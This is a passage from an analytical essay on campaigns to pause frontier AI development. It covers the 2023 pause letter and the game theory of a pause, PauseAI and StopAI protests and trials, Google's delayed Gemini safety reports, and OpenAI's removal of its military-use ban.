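A pause, though, means delaying something one would otherwise have done, and there is no sign that OpenAI had a training run ready to start. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had gone seven months without starting to train GPT-5 when the letter appeared. Long gaps were normal for the company, which had finished training GPT-4 more than two years after releasing GPT-3. It needed the time to obtain chips, collect data and run small experiments, and it could do this while truthfully saying that it was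 not training the next model.

Altman also gave a technical reason unrelated to the letter. He thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, and said "We'll make them better in other ways", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). He was partly right. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 with about three times GPT-4's estimated computation, was widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Companies still went on to much larger training runs.

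OpenAI did not accept the idea of a pause either. Altman told the senators that the letter framed the issue wrongly, and asked what companies were supposed to do when the six months ended. That November he said OpenAI was working on GPT-5, and in May 2024 the company announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The gap before that training began looks like an ordinary interval between two large projects.

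One weakness of the demand for a six-month pause was that six months was shorter than the usual interval between OpenAI's largest training runs. The company could have agreed to pause between runs and lost almost nothing.

### Why stopping alone loses

Google had no such gap, and a real pause would have cost it something. How much depended mostly on what its rivals did. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or keep training. The table gives invented values for each outcome in billions of dollars, with A's first. These values include profit and whatever value the companies' leaders put on safety.

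| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A trains | 5, −2 | 2, 2 |

If B trains, A gets 2 by training and −2 by pausing, so pausing alone costs A $4 billion, as in the earlier example. If B pauses, A gets 5 by training and 3 by pausing. A does better by training in both cases, and so does B. Both companies therefore train and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to pause doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its own.

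Now suppose the leaders are frightened enough of the technology that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to them instead of 5. A joint pause becomes the best outcome for both. But A still has to guess what B will do. If p is the probability that B really stops, A can expect:

value of pausing = 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

value of training = 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2

Pausing is better for a company only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will pause too. Two companies that would both rather stop may keep training because neither is that sure.

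Inspection helps by limiting the damage. If inspectors would discover a secret run within weeks, A could restart and end up with 1.5 instead of −2. Pausing is then worth 3p + 1.5(1 − p), and A should choose it whenever p is above one third. Inspection can even make the agreement hold in the original version, where the companies are tempted to cheat. If early discovery cut the reward for cheating from 5 to 2.5, a company would do better to keep the agreement and get 3.

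Having more companies makes this harder. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Without inspection, that is below the 80% A needs.

It is hard to know which version describes the real companies. Tegmark thinks their chief executives are trapped, and said in 2025 that they "just feel an irresistible pressure to keep going" (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). He may be right, but any chief executive has an incentive to tell a campaigner that he would stop if the others did. A company could have shown it was serious by publicly offering to stop on that condition, as marchers would demand in 2026, but none of the five did so in 2023.

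The closest any company came to pausing was in September 2023, when Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise depended on Anthropic's own precautions, not on what its rivals did, and Anthropic could rewrite it.

The payoff from a joint pause might also have been lower than 3. Some people who feared advanced AI argued that chips would keep improving during the halt, so developers would make one large jump when it ended instead of several small ones. If so, a joint pause might have been no better than racing, and the companies would have had no reason to agree to one even with perfect inspection. American competition law was another possible obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can be illegal. A government moratorium would have resolved the legal problem and much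 of the mistrust, which is a good reason to think governments were always the more promising target.

### The biologists who did stop

The Future of Life Institute's favourite precedent for a pause worked without a government order. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics, for instance, or bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for most of the work to resume.

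The recombinant DNA moratorium was easier to achieve because few laboratories could do the work. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had published the basic method only in 1973, and the specialists who could use it mostly knew one another. AI in 2023 was a better candidate for a pause on this count, since only a handful of companies could train a model beyond GPT-4. It was also easier to inspect, because a frontier training run needs a building full of chips, while a biologist could do a forbidden experiment on an ordinary laboratory bench. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark pointed out that such a facility can be detected from space.

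Enforcement was mostly informal at first. A biologist who ignored the request risked angering colleagues who would later review his papers and grant applications. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines for the research it funded, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Public bodies paid for most of the work, so the people who wanted caution also had influence over the budget. By contrast, OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, wanted the company to move quickly.

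The commercial stakes differed even more. A biologist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to someone else but kept his salary. Stanford University applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in 1974, so people could already see money in it, but no product or industry existed yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, in 1976, after the moratorium was over. OpenAI, by contrast, already had $10 billion from Microsoft. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

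Berg's group had also asked for less. Their request covered only particular kinds of experiment in molecular biology, and they proposed a meeting early the next year where scientists would decide what to do next.

The 1976 guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, but compliance was voluntary for the private firms that later entered the field.

### Was the letter meant to stop anyone?

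Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his aim had been to legitimise a worry that people were afraid to voice in case others called them Luddites. He was "overwhelmed" by how well this had gone, and cited Senate hearings, opinion polls and the coming summit in Britain.

Tegmark later said the March 2023 letter had a goal other than getting companies to pause. He probably wasn't inventing this, because most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring said the same, though the explanation was convenient once no company had paused. A fair test of the letter is whether it changed what the public and governments did.

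In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but nobody can separate the letter's effect on that rise from the effects of other events in those months. Millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology.

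The letter's influence on polling questions is easier to see. Within a week, YouGov had asked Americans about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. The question was new and respondents had nothing at stake, so their support may have been shallow, but politicians could now cite the figure.

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied to the institute's letter with an open letter of their own. They found parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed with its main message. They promised rules for the most powerful general models and asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a world summit.

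The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and governments were discussing general-purpose models before 2023, so the letter at most strengthened the case for the Act's rules on those models. The final Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4's training is estimated to have used more computation than that, so the Act covers the models the institute was worried about, but it still allows developers to train them.

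The British government changed course quickly. On 29 March, the day after the letter became public, it published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator. On 7 June it announced a global summit on AI safety. The letter may well have contributed, but the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* had appeared only eight days before the announcement, signed by Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement had much the same purpose as the one Tegmark described, to make severe risks easier to talk about.

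Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the British process the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* noted that this was a subtle change from his original goal. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that committed them to cooperate on safety but not to slow AI development.

President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. The threshold was nearly five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and a company that filed its reports could train any model. The order grew out of work the White House had begun before the letter, including its 2022 AI principles, and no public document shows that the letter caused it.

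President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded the order's training-compute threshold.

A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) listed the order, the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act as progress. Aguirre did not show that the letter had produced them, and he acknowledged that the companies had "if anything" sped up. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) had joked that the pause was "more like a firing gun". There is no evidence that the letter made companies hurry, and ChatGPT's success adequately explains the rush.

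Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, saw a different harm, telling Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had an interest in the matter, since Inflection was training its own large models that year. His objection would matter much more if the plan were to persuade the companies than if it were to have governments force them.

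Tegmark's defence is partly right. The letter helped make a pause something that legislators and pollsters could discuss, as one would expect from the work of Amenta and colleagues. But the companies could share a respectable worry, testify about it and sign statements about it without giving up a training run.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

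The statement repairs some of the 2023 letter's faults. It sets conditions for lifting the ban instead of a six-month limit that critics could call too short, and a company could accept it without stopping the products it sells today. But it has no threshold, whereas the 2023 letter had at least an awkward one, "more powerful than GPT-4". A developer therefore can't tell which training run would be the first illegal one, and the institute named nobody to judge when scientists agree or the public has consented. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", which is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition".

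The coalition was far wider than before. Its signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen. O'Brien described the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters while the Trump White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. This approach made sense because the campaign now needed a law. Tegmark told O'Brien he wanted to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in".

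More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the end of the first day, according to Akhil, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 within about a month. Growth then slowed. In July 2026 the statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, but that number was the same in February and June 2026, so it is probably not a live count. The lower figure is safer to use, and is still more than twice the total for the 2023 letter.

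The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark cited the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes anyone who was unsure or wanted modest regulation.

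Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers and did not expect them to sign. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'*. In November OpenAI warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic and recommended shared safety principles and testing before release, but it did not endorse a prohibition. Days later Microsoft announced a new team to build what it called humanist superintelligence, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reported.

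## 2023 to 2025: street protests, blockades and hunger strikes

In May 2023, Joep Meindertsma put his job running a Dutch software company on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the name, and the institute later became the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI held its first protest that same month, with about five people at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

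PauseAI's demands go further than the letter's. It calls for a pause in training the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely. A treaty would enforce the pause, and an international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, would decide when training may resume. No company could grant that alone. PauseAI's organisers say they protest mainly to show politicians how many people care, so a rally outside an AI company's office is only partly aimed at the company.

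PauseAI's insistence on staying within the law caused a split. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. In February 2024 it held a protest at OpenAI with Sam Kirchner, who was then campaigning as No AGI (artificial general intelligence). Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law openly, but Elmore would not allow it. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. The two men founded StopAI the same year.

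PauseAI US and StopAI protest very differently. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign a promise of nonviolence, turns away placards that show blood, and assigns one person to keep the pavement clear. StopAI's members have chained doors shut and heckled people who share many of their fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes one member shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter.

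StopAI's demand is also much larger. It wanted the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and ban its development permanently, according to a statement quoted in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In a press release quoted by WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to people in AI, but that neither a pause nor a complete stop was radical to the general public. Polls give him some support, but very few of the people who agree with a pollster will protest outside an office.

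Neither group has much money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries between 2023 and mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every eight minutes. StopAI appears to have had far less than PauseAI, and in mid-2025 it held its weekly meetings in a San Francisco sports bar and a Berkeley pub.

### The main actions

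The table leaves out the February 2024 protest, which was partly about OpenAI's military work.

| Date | Who and where | Demand | Turnout | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI, Microsoft's office in Brussels | Pause frontier training | About 5 | None known |
| 2023 | Two PauseAI supporters, King's Cross, London | Pause frontier training | 2 | None known |
| November 2023 | PauseAI, the Bletchley Park summit | Binding international treaties | Not reported | Aimed at governments |
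| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI, in 13 countries | A pause, agreed at the coming Seoul summit | Not reported | Aimed mainly at governments |
| 22 February 2025 | StopAI, OpenAI's offices in San Francisco | Permanent ban on AGI | Three arrests | OpenAI called the police |
| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI, Google DeepMind in London | Keep promises on safety reports | About 60 | A general statement |
| 25 July 2025 | StopAI, OpenAI's offices | Stop building AGI | Not reported | None known |
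| 29 August 2025 | PauseAI's British branch, letter to Google DeepMind | Keep promises on safety reports | 60 parliamentarians | Denied a breach, named some outside testers |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter's hunger strike, Anthropic | A meeting, and a call to end AI development | 1 | None from the chief executive |
| September 2025 | Michaël Trazzi's hunger strike, Google DeepMind | A conditional promise to stop | 2 strikers | No such promise |

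OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4o, on the day of the 2024 protests. Throughout the period, protests grew from a very small base while the companies kept to their own release schedules.

### StopAI at OpenAI's doors

On Saturday 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on Third Street and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

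Unlike the Greensboro sit-ins, the blockade did not keep paying customers away. OpenAI's customers reach it through the internet and its models run in data centres elsewhere, so blocking an office door for part of a Saturday stopped almost nothing that earned OpenAI money or trained a model. A weekday blockade would have annoyed more employees, but they could have worked from home.

StopAI may have hoped for more from the trial, because a criminal defendant can ask a court to compel evidence, including information that companies normally keep private. In November 2025 a member of the defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre where Sam Altman was being interviewed and served him with a subpoena. This brought StopAI more national coverage than the blockade had. But the court quashed the subpoena in December, and Altman didn't have to testify.

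Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* named the three defendants as Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a former professor at City College of San Francisco. Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. At a press conference before the trial, she said her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Gazetteer was the only outlet to answer the group's emailed invitation to the press conference.

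Necessity is a hard defence for a protester to win. In California, a defendant generally has to show that the danger was imminent and that there was no adequate legal alternative. The police had offered these protesters a legal place to protest a few feet away. Stuart Russell, who had helped the Future of Life Institute with the 2023 letter, testified as an expert for the defence, but in June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts: two for trespass and interfering with a business, one for unlawful assembly and one for refusing to disperse.

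Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The case took about sixteen months and placed very little burden on OpenAI. By then Kaufmyn and her colleagues were demonstrating outside City Hall instead because she said legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

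StopAI had meanwhile nearly fallen apart. According to the group's public statement, in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a fellow member who had refused him access to its funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. StopAI expelled Kirchner and told the police and the companies about its concerns. On the morning of Friday 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. The defendants had planned a press conference on the courthouse steps for the same morning.

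Shortly before 11 am, San Francisco police received a call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told staff there to stay inside, circulated pictures of the man, and asked employees to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing its logo. Later that day, a senior member of OpenAI's security team said there was no sign of an active threat, WIRED reported. Nobody at OpenAI was harmed. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026.

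The alarm disrupted OpenAI more than any of StopAI's planned protests had, but it gave the campaign no leverage. A threat to staff gives a company reason to hire guards and call the police, but not to change its training plans unless doing so would end the danger. The alarm also hurt uninvolved groups. PauseAI US had to explain publicly that it had refused to work with StopAI since StopAI's founding.

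Researchers disagree about how far these movements' message is to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and a critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Both points seem right. StopAI warned the police about its co-founder, but it had also told its members that the people in a particular building were about to kill everyone they loved.

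Reichstadter went to jail in early December, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. StopAI said in April 2026 that it had removed him and Kirchner during 2025, though he later spoke at the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial.

### Google and the missing safety report

At its London protest that summer, PauseAI made a far smaller demand: that Google keep a promise it had already made. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had signed voluntary commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Under the first commitment in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the seventh and eighth, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they were doing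 this and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without any safety report. When TechCrunch asked why, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow the full launch. Google had by then opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users. What Google published, and when, decides whether the protest could have made a difference:

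| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report |
| 16 April | Published a short model card, and promised a fuller technical report later |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific safety tests, mentioning unnamed outside testers |
| June | Published a long technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models |
| 30 June | (PauseAI's protest) |
| 29 August | Named three outside testers, and said the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model after release |
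| November | Published a model card and a separate safety report for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro |

PauseAI argued in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google had broken the spirit of the first commitment and the letter of the eighth. The second charge is stronger. The first commitment requires a company to assess risks before release but not to publish the results by then, and Google maintained that it had run the tests. The words "as appropriate" also let the company decide how much outside evaluation to consider. Under the eighth, a company that involved no government still has to say so, and when Fortune asked Google in April whether the British institute had tested the model, Google did not answer.

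The seventh commitment, on public transparency, sets no deadline for reports, so a company can publish one months after the public starts using a model and still claim to have been transparent. The first two demands in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* could have closed this gap. PauseAI wanted Google to accept that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models. The third demand was for Google to say, for each release, which government agencies and outside organisations were testing the model and when.

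On 30 June, PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google's offices in King's Cross. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that about 60 people came, though the group had expected more than 100. It was PauseAI's largest protest up to then. Joseph Miller, who was director of its British branch by the time of the mock trial, had held a two-man demonstration in the same area in 2023.

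Google's public statement did not change after the protest. Beforehand, the company told Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, that it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting". A week later, Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* printed the same statement word for word.

The protest did not produce the missing technical report either, because Google had released it beforehand. Google had promised a detailed report in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, once the 2.5 models became generally available. PauseAI's timeline, written to advertise the coming protest, mentions further technical reports and complains that they did not name the outside testers. Journalists and policy experts had been criticising the report's absence since early April, when Fortune (2025) described it as a failure to keep earlier promises,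 including one to the White House. If outside pressure hurried Google at all that spring, it probably came from these critics.

PauseAI's next step was more effective. Members of its British branch emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group released a letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories called Google's delay a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

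But Google also gave TIME some of the information it had withheld in April. It said it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but conceded that the institute had received the model only after the public release. This met part of the third demand, for one model and five months late. The reporter deserves some of the credit for asking, but had a story to ask about because PauseAI had collected the signatures.

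Google did better with its next release, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card on 18 November, the day it launched the model. A separate report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covered the model's most serious risks. The British institute tested this model before release, and PauseAI's British branch claims some of the credit for the earlier access. In December Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the institute and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested Gemini 3.

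The campaign may deserve a little credit. The timing fits, and MPs had complained about this practice. But the law was also changing. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models report to the EU before putting them on the market. In September, California passed a law that would require frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Google would have needed something like the November reports anyway. Earlier access for the British institute is harder to explain by those laws, so it is the change most likely to have come from the campaign.

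This is roughly what one would expect on Luders's account. Letting a government laboratory test a model a few weeks early burdens Google very little compared with stopping a training run, so even mild embarrassment in Parliament might be enough to get Google to do it. Google still gave PauseAI no general definition of deployment and no fixed timetable for reports, and none of this slowed Gemini 3.

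### Two hunger strikes

In early September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence and call for an end to AI development. He told Futurism on the ninth day that none of the companies had a right to endanger his family's life. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

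Amodei had already more or less met the second demand when he signed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in 2023. Meeting Reichstadter would have taken only an hour, but it would also have shown future protesters that refusing food gets a meeting with the chief executive. Calling for an end to AI development would have meant rejecting Anthropic's entire business.

Trazzi, who had made a documentary about a failed Californian AI safety bill, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices a few days after Reichstadter. Another activist, Denys Sheremet, joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons. Waite (2025) interviewed the London strikers for the culture magazine Dazed in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*.

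Trazzi asked Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other leading developer agreed to stop too. This demand for a conditional pause was clever because a company that made the promise would lose no business until all its rivals had made it too. If chief executives really are trapped in a race they dislike, as Tegmark believes, they should be glad to make it.

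As in the earlier two-company example, a company could make the promise without meaning it, and Trazzi did not say how anyone would check. A statement from Hassabis would therefore not have proved much about what Google would do, but campaigners could have used it to ask the other companies for the same statement. Hassabis did not make the statement that autumn.

Hunger strikes have worked better against prisons. When suffragettes refused food in British jails, the government feared a death in custody so much that in 1913 it passed a law to release them until they recovered. Anthropic and Google were not holding anybody, so Reichstadter could go home whenever he liked, and most people would have blamed him rather than Amodei if he had come to serious harm. A strike outside an office can therefore put pressure on a company only through its reputation or the consciences of its staff. Trazzi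 addressed DeepMind's employees directly, but he was asking them to risk their careers for a cause their employer already claimed to take seriously.

### The case for protest, and the comparison with GM crops

Supporters of protest say a few dozen people shouldn't be expected to stop Google, because protests work slowly, by changing opinion and building an organisation that can act when a crisis comes. PauseAI's organisers tell of a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she needed more public support before she could act, as few voters had written to her about AI.

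In 2023, Charlie Harrison found a hopeful precedent in the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, which moved quickly. The first shipments of GM soybeans from America reached Europe in late 1996. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against them, and newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein food". In 1998 and 1999, British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999, five EU governments declared they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crop from late 1998 until May 2004. The industry included large companies such as Monsanto and had the American government's support.

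In a 2025 review of studies of protest, Michael Dickens gave most weight to natural experiments, in which something like the weather makes a protest larger in one place than in another. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country, and rain kept people at home in some counties. After allowing for how often it rains in a county, rain on one day is unrelated to how that county usually votes, so if dry counties later swung further to the Republicans, the larger rallies probably caused it. Using this comparison, Madestam and colleagues estimated that each extra protester won the Republicans between 7 and 14 votes in the 2010 elections. Dickens concluded that peaceful protests very probably work in settings like these, but was much less certain about others.

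The evidence also favours Elmore's methods over StopAI's. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in America between 1960 and 1972 and found that peaceful ones raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones in 1968 pushed white voters towards the Republicans. The violent protests he studied were riots, so a padlocked door is not really comparable, though an armed man threatening OpenAI's staff would have been.

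These studies measure votes, which could affect AI companies indirectly, through laws, but the protests up to 2025 were tiny. If each of the 60 people outside DeepMind had been as effective as a Tea Party protester, together they would have moved between 420 and 840 votes in a country with about 48 million registered voters. This estimate is generous, because the Tea Party had a major political party to vote for and PauseAI did not.

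Growth could solve this in time. PauseAI's British branch estimates that attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months, and it imagines a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open treaty negotiations. At that rate, growing from 60 people in June 2025 to a million would take about 14 doublings, or 98 months, which puts the march around August 2033. The organisers point out that a frightening AI accident, which nobody can plan on, might speed this up a great deal.

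The campaign against GM food didn't need anything like a million marchers, because it could work through people who had power over the companies, starting with shoppers. They could refuse the GM food they objected to, and ordinary soya cost little more. They also had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food, because in March 1996 the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Most of what PauseAI and StopAI feared, by contrast, lay in future AI models, while the current ones were useful and often free. Someone who cancelled a chatbot subscription in 2025 was therefore protesting about a product that did not exist yet.

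The supermarkets mattered even more. They stood between the biotechnology companies and the public, made little extra money from GM ingredients, and feared losing customers to a competitor that dropped them first, so they had good reason to give in. The nearest equivalents in AI are the cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers and sell their models to businesses. But Microsoft and Amazon had invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google was a frontier developer. Unlike a supermarket dropping Monsanto's soya, Microsoft would have damaged its own prospects by dropping OpenAI, so its Brussels office was a poor place to start looking for an ally. Large corporate customers with no stake in a developer might have been easier to persuade, but neither group made them a main target.

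Campaigners against GM crops had a decisive advantage because companies could not sell a new GM crop in the EU without approval, and a few hostile governments could stop a crop by refusing to agree. AI companies needed no such approval to train a model in the United States or Britain, and the EU's AI Act does not require it either. PauseAI therefore has to persuade governments to create a power to refuse approval, and then to use it. Its letter to Hassabis relied on the closest thing Britain had to such a power, an institute that could test a model if the company chose to hand it over.

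The campaigners against GM crops also began with far more supporters and experience. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were about 25 years old when the soybeans arrived, with millions of supporters and a long record of protests that led to arrests. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk, and the following year a jury acquitted all 28 defendants of criminal damage. The defendants had persuaded the jurors that the maize threatened neighbouring crops. Kaufmyn's jury heard from one of the world's best-known AI researchers but did not accept that the danger from OpenAI excused the use of a padlock.

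Greenpeace could exploit the soybean shipments because it already existed, which supports one part of PauseAI's argument, since PauseAI also wants to be ready. Its budget was less than $600,000 over three years, so even a small chance of success might justify the money. But the companies trained several generations of models while the movement was getting ready, and a pause won in the 2030s could not undo them.

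Even the campaign against GM crops succeeded only in Europe. In the United States, GM varieties rose from 54% of soybean acreage in 2000 to 94% in 2014. European shoppers could still avoid eating GM food, but a European ban on frontier AI training would not protect Europeans from the dangers PauseAI fears most if American companies carried on.

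## 2024 and 2025: OpenAI drops its military-use ban and takes defence work

OpenAI had barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare", but on 10 January 2024 it deleted those words without an announcement. Critics wanted the company to keep its existing rule, a much smaller demand than that of PauseAI and StopAI, which wanted developers to give up their main business.

OpenAI wrote in its public list of policy changes only that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", as Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* noted. The deletion of the ban went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it that Friday in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Intercept had already reported in 2023 that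 OpenAI would not say whether it meant to enforce the ban, as the Pentagon was becoming more interested in the company's products.

### What OpenAI deleted and what it kept

The old policy was a list of forbidden activities. One was "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and OpenAI gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the rewrite, OpenAI put four general rules at the top of the page. The table compares the relevant lines, using the news reports, a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) and a copy of the new rules on WiredWhite's website.

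| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military work | Ban on "military and warfare" | No mention | The ban went |
| Weapons | Ban on "weapons development" | Ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons" | The ban stayed, and now covered use |
| Physical harm | Ban on activity with a "high risk of physical harm" | "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" | The test moved from risk to harm |
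| Hacking | Ban on generating malware | Ban on "unauthorized activities" that breach a system's security | Unclear whether a government could authorise an attack |
| Law | Ban on illegal activity | "Comply with applicable laws" | Little change |

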